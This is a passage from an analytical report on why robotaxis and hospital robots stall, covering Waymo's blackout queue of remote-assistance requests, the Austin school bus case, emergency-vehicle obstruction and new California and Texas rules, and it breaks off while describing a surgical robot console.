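The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with vehicles. There were 1,593 stops and 829 cars in the area, an average of about 1.9 stops per car.

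Waymo argues that even the correct number overstates its effect on traffic. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as a crowded merge or another stationary vehicle, and some of the cars that people retrieved had parked out of the way. The company also says it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews the stop. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than four crossings for each one.

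However, the high share of cars that drove on shows only that few needed retrieval. A car that blocked an intersection for 40 minutes and then left would count as a success by this measure. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, so they add up to at least 53 hours. The true total could be several times higher, but Waymo has not disclosed how long the stops lasted.

The city described more serious problems than Waymo did. In its January filing, Waymo said it could not speculate about first responders' experience, but knew of two cars they had moved by hand. In its report on the city supervisors' hearing of 2 March 2026, SFCTA said there had been at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also said that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to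 two fires, including the one at the substation.

Emergency workers had trouble reaching Waymo, too. The company told the hearing that the surge in requests had delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, and city officials said one response took almost an hour. This was a common-cause failure, because the same surge stopped the cars and slowed the hotline used to report them.

Waymo apologised at the hearing. Its representatives agreed with the city that first responders should not have to move its cars, but declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many cars the company had per remote agent, or when it would have more capacity.

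In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written soon after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considers three possible explanations for the jams: the wireless network failed, the cars rejected all the advice they received, or the company mismanaged an overload of requests. Waymo's accounts suggest an overload, but they don't show whether better management would have shortened it. Smith also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam, if an agent answers the car at the back first, that car still can't move until the one in front does.

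Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so its staff can act sooner. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars context and reduces their need for confirmation. At the hearing, the company said it had increased training for hotline staff and created a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

Marking blackout areas should reduce stalls without simply making the cars less cautious. A signal that looks dark might be broken, hidden by glare or facing another road. If the software has reliable information that the whole district has no power, a signal that isn't working is by far the most likely explanation, and the car has less reason to ask for help. The information has to stay current. When power returns street by street, a car might treat a working red light as dead if its camera can't see the light clearly and the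 map still shows a blackout.

### How a queue can stop most of a fleet

A request system that copes easily on an ordinary day can fail within minutes, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis and 40 assistants, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, so the assistants can answer 80 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request for every 20 minutes of driving. The fleet therefore sends about 39 requests a minute, and about half of the assistants are free.

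During a blackout, each car needs help after every 2 minutes of driving and stands still until it gets an answer. If all 800 cars were moving, they would send 400 requests a minute, five times what the assistants can handle. The queue doesn't grow forever, because waiting cars send no new requests. Once it settles, each car gets an answer every

800 ÷ 80 = 10 minutes.

Each car drives for 2 of every 10 minutes and stands still for the other 8, so at any moment 640 of the 800 cars are stopped. Assistants are helping 40 of them, and the other 600 are in the queue.

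The fleet stalls quickly. If all the cars are moving when the surge starts, and their requests come at random times, about 400 are stopped after two minutes and nearly 600 after five. If the operator takes an hour to react, the fleet will be stalled for most of that hour. An automatic alert like Waymo's therefore helps, but it saves little time if staff then need half an hour to decide what to do.

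| Change | Answers per minute | Cars stopped at any time |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 640 |
| 80 assistants instead of 40 | 160 | 480 |
| 160 assistants | 320 | At least 160 |
| One request per 10 minutes of driving | 76 | About 40, more during bursts |

Doubling the staff still leaves 480 cars stopped, and quadrupling it leaves 160 stopped while assistants answer their questions. Reducing each car's requests to one for every 10 minutes of driving works much better, because the original 40 assistants can then just keep up. Each car asks once every 10.5 minutes, including the 30 seconds for an answer, so the fleet sends about 76 requests a minute and the assistants can answer 80. Waymo's decision to make its cars ask less often in a blackout therefore seems more promising than hiring alone.

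The operator could also take cars off the road. If each car sends a request every 2 minutes, 40 assistants can keep up with only 200 cars, so 600 would have to park. Zoox wrote in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. But cars returning to the depot pass through more dark intersections and send more requests. Waymo wrote in its first account that it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves.

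If remote assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, a car blocking a fire engine waits about 8 minutes, like the rest. Moving its request to the front of the queue adds only half a minute of work, but a person or program has to notice that a fire engine is behind the car. The hotline firefighters could use to report this needs its own staff, so that the same surge of requests doesn't overwhelm it.

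These figures may make the system look worse than it is, because they assume that every question needs a human answer and that waiting cars stay in traffic. If the cars answered four out of five questions themselves, they would need help only once every 10 minutes. A long queue would also do much less harm if each car pulled over after 30 seconds without an answer, though there may be nowhere to pull over at a busy intersection.

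### When the answer is wrong

On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

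Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash. The NTSB released these preliminary findings in March and had not yet determined the probable cause.

The car at first responded correctly by stopping and asking the right question. The agent's answer then caused the problem to be missed, because afterward neither the car nor the agent had any sign that something was wrong.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office says the Austin incident casts doubt on this. A possible explanation is that the software mainly checks whether a suggested path is safe. The agent in Austin answered a question about the bus rather than suggesting a path, and if nobody was in the road, a collision check would have found nothing to reject.

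The software could instead weigh the human's answer against its own evidence. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that the bus has active signals, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. Before the answer, the odds that the signals are active are 9 to 1. An agent says "No" in 2% of cases when they are active and in 98% when they aren't, so after a "No" the odds become

9 × 0.02/0.98 = 0.18 to 1,

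which is still a 16% chance that the car is about to pass a bus illegally. If a second agent also says "No" and makes mistakes independently of the first, the chance falls to about 0.4%. In practice it would fall less, because both agents may be looking at the same blurred picture. A second opinion also takes up more of the agents' time, so requiring one for every question would make a backlog more likely. Reserving it for cases where the human and the software disagree strongly would cost much less.

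Waymo's problem with school buses goes beyond this one answer. In December 2025, the company recalled 3,067 cars that could pass stopped school buses, and said it had finished updating their software in November. Most of the reported incidents happened after that, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In November 2026, the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented six. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. It is unclear how many of the incidents involved a remote agent.

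Remote assistants have a different attention problem from the Uber operator in Tempe, who had to stay alert through long, uneventful drives. They receive a stream of short tasks, each in a scene they haven't been following. An assistant who joins after the bus has stopped, for example, doesn't see it pull in and switch on its lights. A few seconds of recorded video could help but would slow the answer.

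In their letters, the companies describe many precautions but don't report how often agents give wrong answers. Waymo measures its agents' correctness and speed, suspends their certification after a mistake, and retrains them every six months. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Without error rates, outsiders can't tell whether these differences matter. If a company rewards both speed and correctness, the two may conflict when hundreds of cars are waiting and agents are most tempted to hurry.

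### Whether to regulate remote help

Remote assistance makes a cautious robot more practical. A car that can get an answer in seconds can ask about many doubtful scenes without stopping for long at each one, whereas sending somebody to the car could take half an hour. The answers can also improve the software. Motional trains its software on plans its agents have reviewed, so its cars should need less help in future.

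Waymo, the best-known service using remote help, says its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas over their first 127 million driverless miles. This is the company's own comparison, and it only counts crashes, so it doesn't include the harm done when a stopped car delays an ambulance.

When Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced its report, it said he would introduce a bill to set federal standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how much latency is acceptable and what companies must report. The office particularly criticises Waymo's centres in the Philippines, where agents hold Philippine driving licences instead of US ones. It argues that distance adds delay, that traffic rules differ and that foreign law may not protect the data. Waymo replies that it trains these agents on local US road rules and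 leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States.

The two best-documented failures give little support to rules about where remote agents work. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, and a 100-millisecond difference can't explain why cars waited for minutes in San Francisco. Standards for response times during a surge in requests, and for what a car does when nobody answers, would more directly address what happened in the San Francisco blackout. Published error rates would help with errors like the one in Austin.

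Waymo opposes new rules of this kind. It told California's regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rulemaking needed to address. Its reasons were that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark traffic signals and that it had identified improvements. It also objected to a fixed response time for passengers who call for support, saying that staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars handle more on their own.

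That is a reasonable objection to setting a staffing ratio, since a ratio that suits today's software could be wasteful next year, but it is a weaker objection to measuring results. Hatlestad (2026) complains in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, an opinion piece for a San Diego climate group, that Waymo reports the length of its stoppages to the state but keeps the figures from the public. Waymo could publish how long its cars wait for answers without revealing how its software works, although competitors would learn something about how well it performs.

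Smith would put the requirement on the vehicle. He argues that a car qualifies as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. If it pauses in a live traffic lane when a human driver would not, it is arguably only Level 3, the level at which a person must be ready to take over. He has also pushed for SAE J3016 to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. A company would then need to show that its cars could get out of the way even if no remote human answered.

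## Stopped robotaxis, emergency services and the rules

A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane can do harm without hitting anyone. It may block an ambulance or leave its passengers stranded on a fast road. If remote staff can't move the car, police officers or firefighters may have to leave other work to do it. Drivers approaching from behind may also fail to stop in time.

### Blocked emergency vehicles

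On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car stopped in the road near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin and blocked an ambulance responding to it. The shooting killed three people and put 14 in hospital. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) report in *When Stopping Fails* that first responders had to steer the car out of the way by hand. They don't say how long the ambulance waited or whether the delay affected any of the victims.

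How much a stopped car delays an ambulance depends largely on the street. The ambulance can go round it in a few seconds on a wide road, but on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, it may have to back out and find another route. Several stopped cars can block the other routes as well. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and cut off access to some of its narrow streets.

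Pulling over doesn't always solve the problem. Tandon and colleagues also describe several robotaxis that pulled over in Austin as a precaution against severe weather. They partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp, and police officers had to move them. In Hollywood in 2025, even a small food delivery robot held up a fire truck when it hesitated while crossing a road.

### Passengers stuck in traffic

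On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures trapped about a dozen Waymo cars after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge. According to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026), some of the cars stood still so long that their batteries ran flat, and some people reported being stuck for hours. Waymo's roadside crew cleared some of the cars and tow trucks removed others. One car caught fire after driving over fireworks, but nobody reported injuries. Waymo said it was working to improve how it operates during major traffic disruptions.

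These cars may have had nothing wrong with them at first, since human drivers were stuck in the same traffic. But a robotaxi's computers and sensors use power even when it is stopped. If they and the air conditioning together draw 3 kW, for example, 10 kWh of charge lasts a little over three hours. Once the battery is flat, a remote assistant can't get the car moving, and a tow truck has to get through the same traffic to reach it. An operator could prevent this by sending cars with little charge away from a big event before it ends.

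Passengers in a stopped car also have to decide whether to get out. In its filing to California's regulator, Waymo says it tells them to stay seated with their seatbelts fastened, but that they can use their own judgement and leave. If the software detects that a trip has been interrupted, support staff contact the passengers. Staying inside is usually sensible on a fast road, where getting out means walking through traffic, but it is less clearly right when the car is in a lane where another vehicle could hit it.

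### The November floods

In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven into flooded roads in Texas. It put tighter weather limits on its cars and said it was working on further software safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). In November, San Francisco had the opposite problem when cars stopped at the water and blocked the road.

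The storm on 18 November brought 59 mm of rain to the centre of San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918. The mayor said at least five Waymo cars had got stuck in flooded streets. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) describes one that stood in the least flooded lane, which other drivers needed. Another stopped at a flooded intersection with a passenger aboard, and Waymo's staff took half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane. It's unclear whether they suggested a path to the car or used the 2 mph tool, which as of February Waymo had used only in training.

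Waymo suspended its service across the Bay Area shortly after 11 a.m. A spokesperson said the company had been monitoring the storm for hours, had reduced the number of cars on the road and was in contact with local emergency managers.

The stops may have come from the caution that Waymo added after the Texas floods. If so, a safeguard against one kind of failure caused another. Stopping is better than driving into deep water, which can endanger passengers, but a car that recognised the flood from further away could turn round and avoid both. Water may instead have disabled some of the cars, and Waymo has not published an explanation for each stop.

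Five days later, Waymo suspended the service again at 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived. It said it was keeping roads clear for first responders, emergency crews and essential city services. Suspending the whole fleet is a fallback that works well for hazards that can be forecast. It keeps the cars from blocking ambulances, but riders lose their transport, in this case during Thanksgiving week.

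Earthquakes strike without warning, and after the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said one could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the road. In The Independent's *Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage*, he calls the blackout an "operational management failure" and argues that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems, which by Waymo's account was about 5 p.m., almost an hour before it did. Even with an earlier suspension, the cars already on the road would have needed somewhere to go.

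### Crashes from behind

The evidence that stopped robotaxis cause crashes is weaker than the evidence that they block roads. Tandon and colleagues cite a 2024 hearing at which the California Assembly's transportation committee was told that driverless cars "stop suddenly" and cause accidents. The claim was general, with no date, place or number of crashes.

The danger depends mainly on speed and on how far the next driver can see. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 37 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and about 115 metres from 105 km/h, a typical speed on a Californian freeway. If a wet road reduces the braking to 4 m/s², stopping from 105 km/h takes about 150 metres. The next driver may not see a robotaxi stopped just beyond a bend until they are closer than that.

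Driverless lorries have an extra problem because they can't place warning triangles on the road, as a human driver normally does after a breakdown. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that US regulators recently granted an exemption that allows these lorries to use warning beacons on the cab when they stop on the shoulder. The head of a truckers' association objected to "relaxing safety standards" for an industry that he says resists transparency. Tests could establish whether beacons warn other drivers as well as triangles do.

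### Sorting incidents by cause

Tandon and colleagues tried to find out why robotaxis stop in the wrong places. They collected 11 cases from news reports, public hearings and official documents and sorted them by which part of the driving system had failed. *Perception* detects what is around the car, *planning* chooses a path, and *control* carries it out through the steering, brakes and motor.

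They assigned two of these labels to seven of the cases and one to the other four. Control appears seven times, planning six and perception five. For example, they assigned perception and planning to the Austin shooting because the car didn't recognise the emergency or choose a position that left room for the ambulance.

These totals are weak evidence of how common each cause is. Some cases mainly involve something other than stopping, such as one about a car that San Francisco police pulled over for driving at night without headlights and another about cars that drove through emergency scenes. Others cover a series of events, such as San Francisco's 2023 complaint that robotaxis repeatedly stopped in traffic lanes and blocked buses and trams.

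The causes are also hard to judge from outside. Tandon and colleagues classify the Cruise dragging as a failure of perception and control, but Exponent's investigation, which had access to the car's data, pointed to perception and planning, since the controls carried out the planner's commands. Tandon and colleagues also classify the North Beach stoppage as a control failure, but a shared cause such as a lost connection seems more likely than ten cars having steering or braking problems at the same moment. None of the three labels fits the blackout well, since the worst problem was a queue for human help.

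The researchers acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently, with no central record. Public records also depend on somebody noticing an incident, so a car that stops for ten minutes in an empty street is less likely to appear in them than one that blocks a fire engine in front of a crowd. These records can show that a kind of failure happens but not how often it happens per mile, and they rarely contain enough detail to establish the cause.

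The cases do support one of the study's proposals, that cars should understand the people who direct traffic. A police officer who can wave a robotaxi out of the way doesn't need to call anyone to move it. Tandon and colleagues cite a neural network that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, taking about 0.6 seconds. The test used a fixed set of gestures under controlled conditions, so smoke, bad weather or a partly hidden officer could make the network much less accurate. The car also has to judge whether the person waving has any authority to direct it. Some commercial robotaxis already respond to police gestures, according to an independent review cited in the study.

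### Fewer crashes, uncounted delays

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. According to the company's own latest figures, reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers travelling the same distance in the same cities. The figures cover the miles its cars have driven with no human driver.

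Outside analyses offer partial support. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling and that the vast majority of incidents involving its cars caused no injuries. Neither result compares the cars with human drivers. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company also put more cars on the road that year.

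Raw crash counts can mislead. California's public dashboard listed 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in 2026 as of 19 November, and Waymo's cars were in 536 of them. Waymo has by far the largest fleet in the state, so it would probably have the most crashes even if its cars were the safest. The count also doesn't separate crashes a robotaxi caused from those in which someone else drove into it.

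Critics can accept these numbers and still object to how companies use them. Tandon and colleagues argue that the industry treats safety mostly as avoiding collisions, and that a car can avoid every collision and still endanger people by obstructing emergency services. Crash reports don't include patients who get worse because an ambulance arrived late.

A rough calculation suggests how much of this hidden harm would cancel the benefit. In February 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year. If human drivers had 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, a figure invented for this example, they would have about 42 over that distance, and a fleet with 95% fewer would have about two. Delays from stopped cars would then have to cause around 40 deaths or serious injuries a year to outweigh the difference. The publicly documented incidents account for far fewer,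 although nobody has looked for such cases systematically.

Waymo's overall case therefore looks strong if its crash figures are even roughly right. But that doesn't show that the stops are justified, because many of them may not prevent crashes. After the blackout, Waymo made its cars request confirmation less often during power outages, which suggests that it considers many of those requests unnecessary. Whether an extra precaution is justified depends on how many crashes it prevents and how much delay it causes.

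### The missing data

That comparison would require the time, place, duration and cause of each stop, and whether the car was in a traffic lane. Engineers could then replay a sample of stops in simulation to estimate what would have happened if the car had kept going. Cities would have to match the stops with the recorded positions of their ambulances and fire engines to find out which of those vehicles were delayed. They would also need the same figures for human-driven cars, which break down and get double-parked too, to tell whether robotaxis obstruct emergency services more than the cars they replace.

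Operators already collect some of this data. The California Public Utilities Commission requires them to report stoppage events, defined as stops that last at least 120 seconds and need outside assistance to resolve. Waymo objected to this definition in 2024, saying it can't always tell without expert review whether assistance was necessary.

That is a fair objection to using the count to measure how often the software fails. It has little bearing on obstruction, because a car that stands in a lane for three minutes blocks it whether or not the car needed help. The count is still a flawed measure of obstruction, because its definition leaves out a 90-second stop in front of a fire engine but can include a five-minute stop where the car is in nobody's way. A more informative measure would be the number of minutes cars spend stationary in live traffic lanes, excluding ordinary queues and red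 lights.

Waymo also treats the stoppage data in its quarterly reports as confidential. At a hearing in January 2026, it claimed confidentiality for the blackout figures too, then decided to release them voluntarily, adding that this did not waive its claim over the quarterly data. The public therefore has no count from an ordinary day to compare with the one from the blackout.

### The federal demand

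The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles on 8 July 2026. Its letter described a "clear pattern" of vehicles that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). The agency told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

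NHTSA calls the inability to handle emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", the term ISO 21448 uses for hazards in equipment that works as designed. It also rejects the excuse that emergencies are rare "edge cases". Both points make it harder for a company to treat a blocked ambulance as bad luck, since its designers should have expected fire scenes.

The letter contains no deadline for a fix, no new reporting duty and no specific penalty. NHTSA says only that it will keep using its existing powers against developers who don't address significant safety concerns. Those powers include investigations and recalls, which it has used for Waymo's school bus problem. The agency has also announced that it is working on safety standards for automated vehicles. Until it finishes them, most of the detailed rules about emergencies come from the states.

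### Licensing in Texas

Texas began licensing driverless services in 2026 under Senate Bill 2807, which it passed in 2025. A company now needs authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. It has to declare that its vehicles can obey traffic laws and reach a minimal risk condition if their driving system fails. It must also give the state a plan explaining how first responders should deal with the vehicles. The department can suspend or revoke an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

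This lets Texas take a dangerous fleet off the road. However, requiring cars to reach a minimal risk condition does little to protect ambulances, because a car stopped in its lane may count as having reached one.

### Emergency calls and closed areas in California

California has gone further. In April 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the vehicles themselves, adopted what it calls the most comprehensive rules in the country. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises them. The provisions on emergencies have applied since 1 July.

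Companies must now keep a telephone line for emergency services and answer it within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let a first responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs. Each robotaxi also needs a voice link so that a firefighter beside it can reach a human within 30 seconds. City officials said one response on Waymo's hotline took almost an hour during the blackout.

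Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless vehicles by sending the company an *emergency geofencing message*, which gives a location and an initial duration. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. If such a system had been in use in Austin, a dispatcher could have kept other robotaxis away from the shooting.

In both cases, the deadline covers only the company's first reaction. The Vehicle Code, as quoted in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires an answer within 30 seconds but sets no deadline for moving the car. The company must send its instruction within two minutes, but a stuck car can't follow it. A geofence also depends on an official finding time to send the message, which is hardest in the first minutes of an emergency.

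The DMV enforces these duties mainly through permits. It can't renew or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it complies with the telephone, voice-link and vehicle-access rules. If cars enter a closed area, the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit. Heavy lorries are exempt from the voice-link rule and the certification, but the DMV can write separate rules for them.

Police officers can now also report a driverless car's traffic offences. Before July, they couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. Under the new system, they send a notice of noncompliance and the DMV reviews what happened, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The manufacturer is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour. The notices cover moving violations, so they may be of little use against a car that has stalled.

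California's DMV now collects its own data on stalls. According to its *Order to Adopt*, a company applying for its first permit to operate a Level 4 service must report every "vehicle immobilization" from the previous 12 months. Before the cars carry paying passengers, these reports could reveal a tendency to stall, as long as the test fleet was large enough and drove in similar conditions.

### The freeway ban

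The new rules also let the DMV restrict where, when and how fast a company's cars drive, and how many the company can operate. Previously, the DMV had fewer options short of suspending a permit. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over similar problems and changed its software. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. The company says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions on Route 101. It has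 also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but continues to test with specialists behind the wheel.

In these cases the cars kept driving when they should have stopped or left the road. Waymo could make them more cautious around cones and flashing lights, but a car that stops for every cone on a freeway would risk being hit from behind. The DMV will need to check how the revised software behaves in harmless scenes as well as in real construction zones, because a car that stops too often would do well on a test that only counted incursions.

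### Fines from 2028

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed Senate Bill 1246, which will apply from July 2028. It addresses cities' complaint that companies currently have no duty to send anyone when a robotaxi causes an obstruction, so dealing with it can fall to local emergency staff. Conklin (2026) makes this complaint on behalf of the League of California Cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*.

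The new law requires companies to send a *local incident technician* immediately when a car blocks traffic or when emergency services ask for one. The technician must have the authority and ability to move the car by hand or tow it. If a shared fault stops a substantial part of a fleet, the company must immediately tell the local authorities where the affected cars are, which would have been useful in North Beach and in the blackout.

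The bill was stricter at earlier stages, as two California Legislature analyses show.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing an obstruction | Within 5 minutes if the car can drive, 30 if it needs staff or a tow | No fixed deadline |
| Technician at the scene | Within 10 minutes, later changed to 20 minutes in 90% of cases | Immediate dispatch; the DMV must set response-time guidelines by July 2028 |
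| Remote staff | One for every three vehicles, later one for every five | Enough to respond immediately to all requests |

A ratio of one remote worker to every five cars would have required at least 600 staff for a fleet of 3,000 cars, when Waymo had about 70 on duty. The final wording is more flexible but could still be hard to meet. In the earlier example of 800 robotaxis in a blackout, answering every request immediately would take more than 160 assistants instead of 40, unless the cars sent requests less often. The law makes an exception when wider telecommunications failures cut off the cars.

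The final law also requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The requirement doesn't apply to remote assistants, who only give advice, so the law would not stop Waymo from using its staff in the Philippines.

A city or county can sue for up to $5,000 each time a company fails to send a technician or report a fleet failure as required. It can also seek up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency operations for more than 30 minutes after an emergency official requests a technician. If a car blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes and the crew asks for a technician after 15, only 25 minutes count, so the larger penalty doesn't apply.

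Even the maximum penalty is small for a large operator. If all 63 cars that people retrieved in the blackout had met the conditions for the larger penalty, which is unlikely, the total would have been $630,000. A court can also consider circumstances beyond the company's control, such as a power cut.

The reporting rules may matter more than the fines. Companies will have to give the DMV quarterly records of immobilisations, obstructions and technicians' response times, and the DMV must publish summary statistics for each manufacturer. Cities could then compare companies and see whether a software update had reduced stalls. The law doesn't require anyone to record how long an ambulance was delayed, so cities will have to work that out from their dispatch records.

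## Robots in hospital corridors and operating rooms

A delivery robot that stalls in a hospital corridor may get in the way of urgent work by blocking a nurse or a patient's bed. If a surgical robot stops during an operation, the staff may have to free its instruments from the patient before they can finish.

### Corridors, doors and lifts

A delivery robot typically finds its position by comparing laser scans with a stored map of the building. It can slow down for people and steer around a trolley by itself, but it also depends on doors and lifts working. Some robots open automatic doors by radio, while the Moxi robot can press buttons with its arm.

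To change floors, the robot calls the lift, waits for the doors to open, checks for space, drives in, and drives out at the right floor. The worst place to stop is across the threshold, where the robot keeps the doors open and puts the lift out of use, so the robot should start to cross only when there is enough room on the far side.

Long delays can occur even when everything works. Suppose a lift arrives every three minutes and is too full for the robot 70% of the time. The robot then waits 3/0.3 = 10 minutes on average. In 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% of trips, the first ten lifts are all too full, and it waits more than half an hour. Hardware checks would find nothing wrong, but a timer on the delivery would reveal the delay whatever its cause. If a medicine had not arrived within 15 minutes, for example, the pharmacy would get an alert and could send a person with a replacement.

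### Who frees a blocked robot

A blocked robot can wait, try another route or ask for help. In *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World*, Benali and Caleb-Solly (2024) staged such situations on video with an assistive robot. In one scene, two wheeled walking frames stand between the robot and a table. The robot recalculates its route and tries again, but it can't push the frames aside because it is built for light loads. The person it is helping suggests moving a frame.

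In another scene, a robot sent to fetch a medicine finds several boxes where it expected one, so it pauses and asks which to take. The pause is justified because bringing the wrong box could do more harm than bringing the right one late.

In a third, more troubling scene, the robot speaks to a person who is facing away, gets no answer and eventually leaves. Benali and Caleb-Solly point out that the person might be asleep but might also have lost consciousness. In that case, a robot that left without alerting anybody would have missed an emergency while following its instructions. These scenes are meant to help designers think through such problems, so they don't show how often they occur.

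*Expect the Unexpected* (2021), a paper from Ben-Gurion University, says that many robot services rely mainly on the robot, its user and the service provider to resolve a failure. It recommends planning in advance for more people to help. A security guard, for instance, could move the robot to a storeroom and its load to a trolley until a technician arrives. The guard must be able to move the robot, so a heavy machine whose wheels lock when it fails needs a brake release that someone unfamiliar with it can find.

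When a robot stalls in a hospital, the nearest person is often a nurse, who has to leave other work to help it, and this is harder in an emergency. *Expect the Unexpected* describes a hypothetical robot that tries to lead people out of a burning building but moves so slowly that it blocks those behind it. A delivery robot that stopped when the fire alarm sounded could also block a corridor while staff were evacuating beds.

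### Documented and plausible harm from delivery robots

In the best-known field study of a hospital delivery robot, *Robots in Organizations* (2008), Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi observed how staff in different parts of one hospital worked with the same kind of robot. Staff on the post-partum wards, which care for mothers after birth, fitted it into their routine, but staff on the medical wards resisted it. They had little tolerance for interruptions and felt the robot made more work for them than it saved, and it often broke down in their busy, cluttered corridors.

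The wards differed mainly in their patients, which affected how the staff worked and used the space. A robot's record on a quiet ward is therefore a poor guide to how often it will stall on a busy one. Hospitals that try out a robot where it is easiest to install may overestimate how well it will work elsewhere.

Today's robots have better sensors, but public evidence about their failures is scarce. In January 2026, Serve Robotics reported 1.25 million deliveries for Moxi but did not report how many times a robot got stuck. In 2021, *Expect the Unexpected* complained that it was hard to find out how robots fail and what fixes them, and suggested that companies cared more about seeming perfect. A robot that only carries supplies is generally not a medical device under US law, so its maker doesn't have to report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). There is also no hospital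 equivalent of California's stoppage reports.

The documented harm is therefore mostly interruptions and extra work. If one in 1,000 of Moxi's 1.25 million deliveries had ended with the robot needing a five-minute rescue, staff would have spent about 100 hours on 1,250 rescues, which is little time for that many deliveries.

Stalled robots could plausibly harm patients, but the harm would come from a few badly timed stalls. A half-hour delay has no consequences for many medicines, but it does for an antibiotic meant for a patient with sepsis. A robot that moves beds could also block a corridor. If it stops with a bed one metre wide in the middle of a corridor 2.4 metres wide, it leaves 0.7 metres on each side, too little for another bed. If it stops against the wall, it leaves 1.4 metres and another bed can pass. Having robots keep to one side wherever possible would be an inexpensive safeguard,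 and it would work even when a robot stopped for an unknown reason.

### From the surgeon's hands to the instrument

In most robotic operations, the surgeon sits at a console a few metres from the patient, watches a magnified picture and moves a pair of controls. The robot copies these movements with thin instruments that enter the body through small cuts.

*Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes each link in this chain for an experimental robot. The console measures the position of the operator's hands, the angle of the wrists and how far the thumb and index finger have closed a pair of levers, which sets how far the instrument's jaws open. It sends the result to the robot 200 times a second. A computer on the patient's side checks whether the command is valid and scales down the movement so that moving a hand 3 cm moves the instrument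 1 cm. A controller running 1,000 times a second then moves the arms, making each instrument pivot at the point where it enters the body so that it doesn't tear the opening. The step from sending a command to updating the robot's target takes at most 8 milliseconds.

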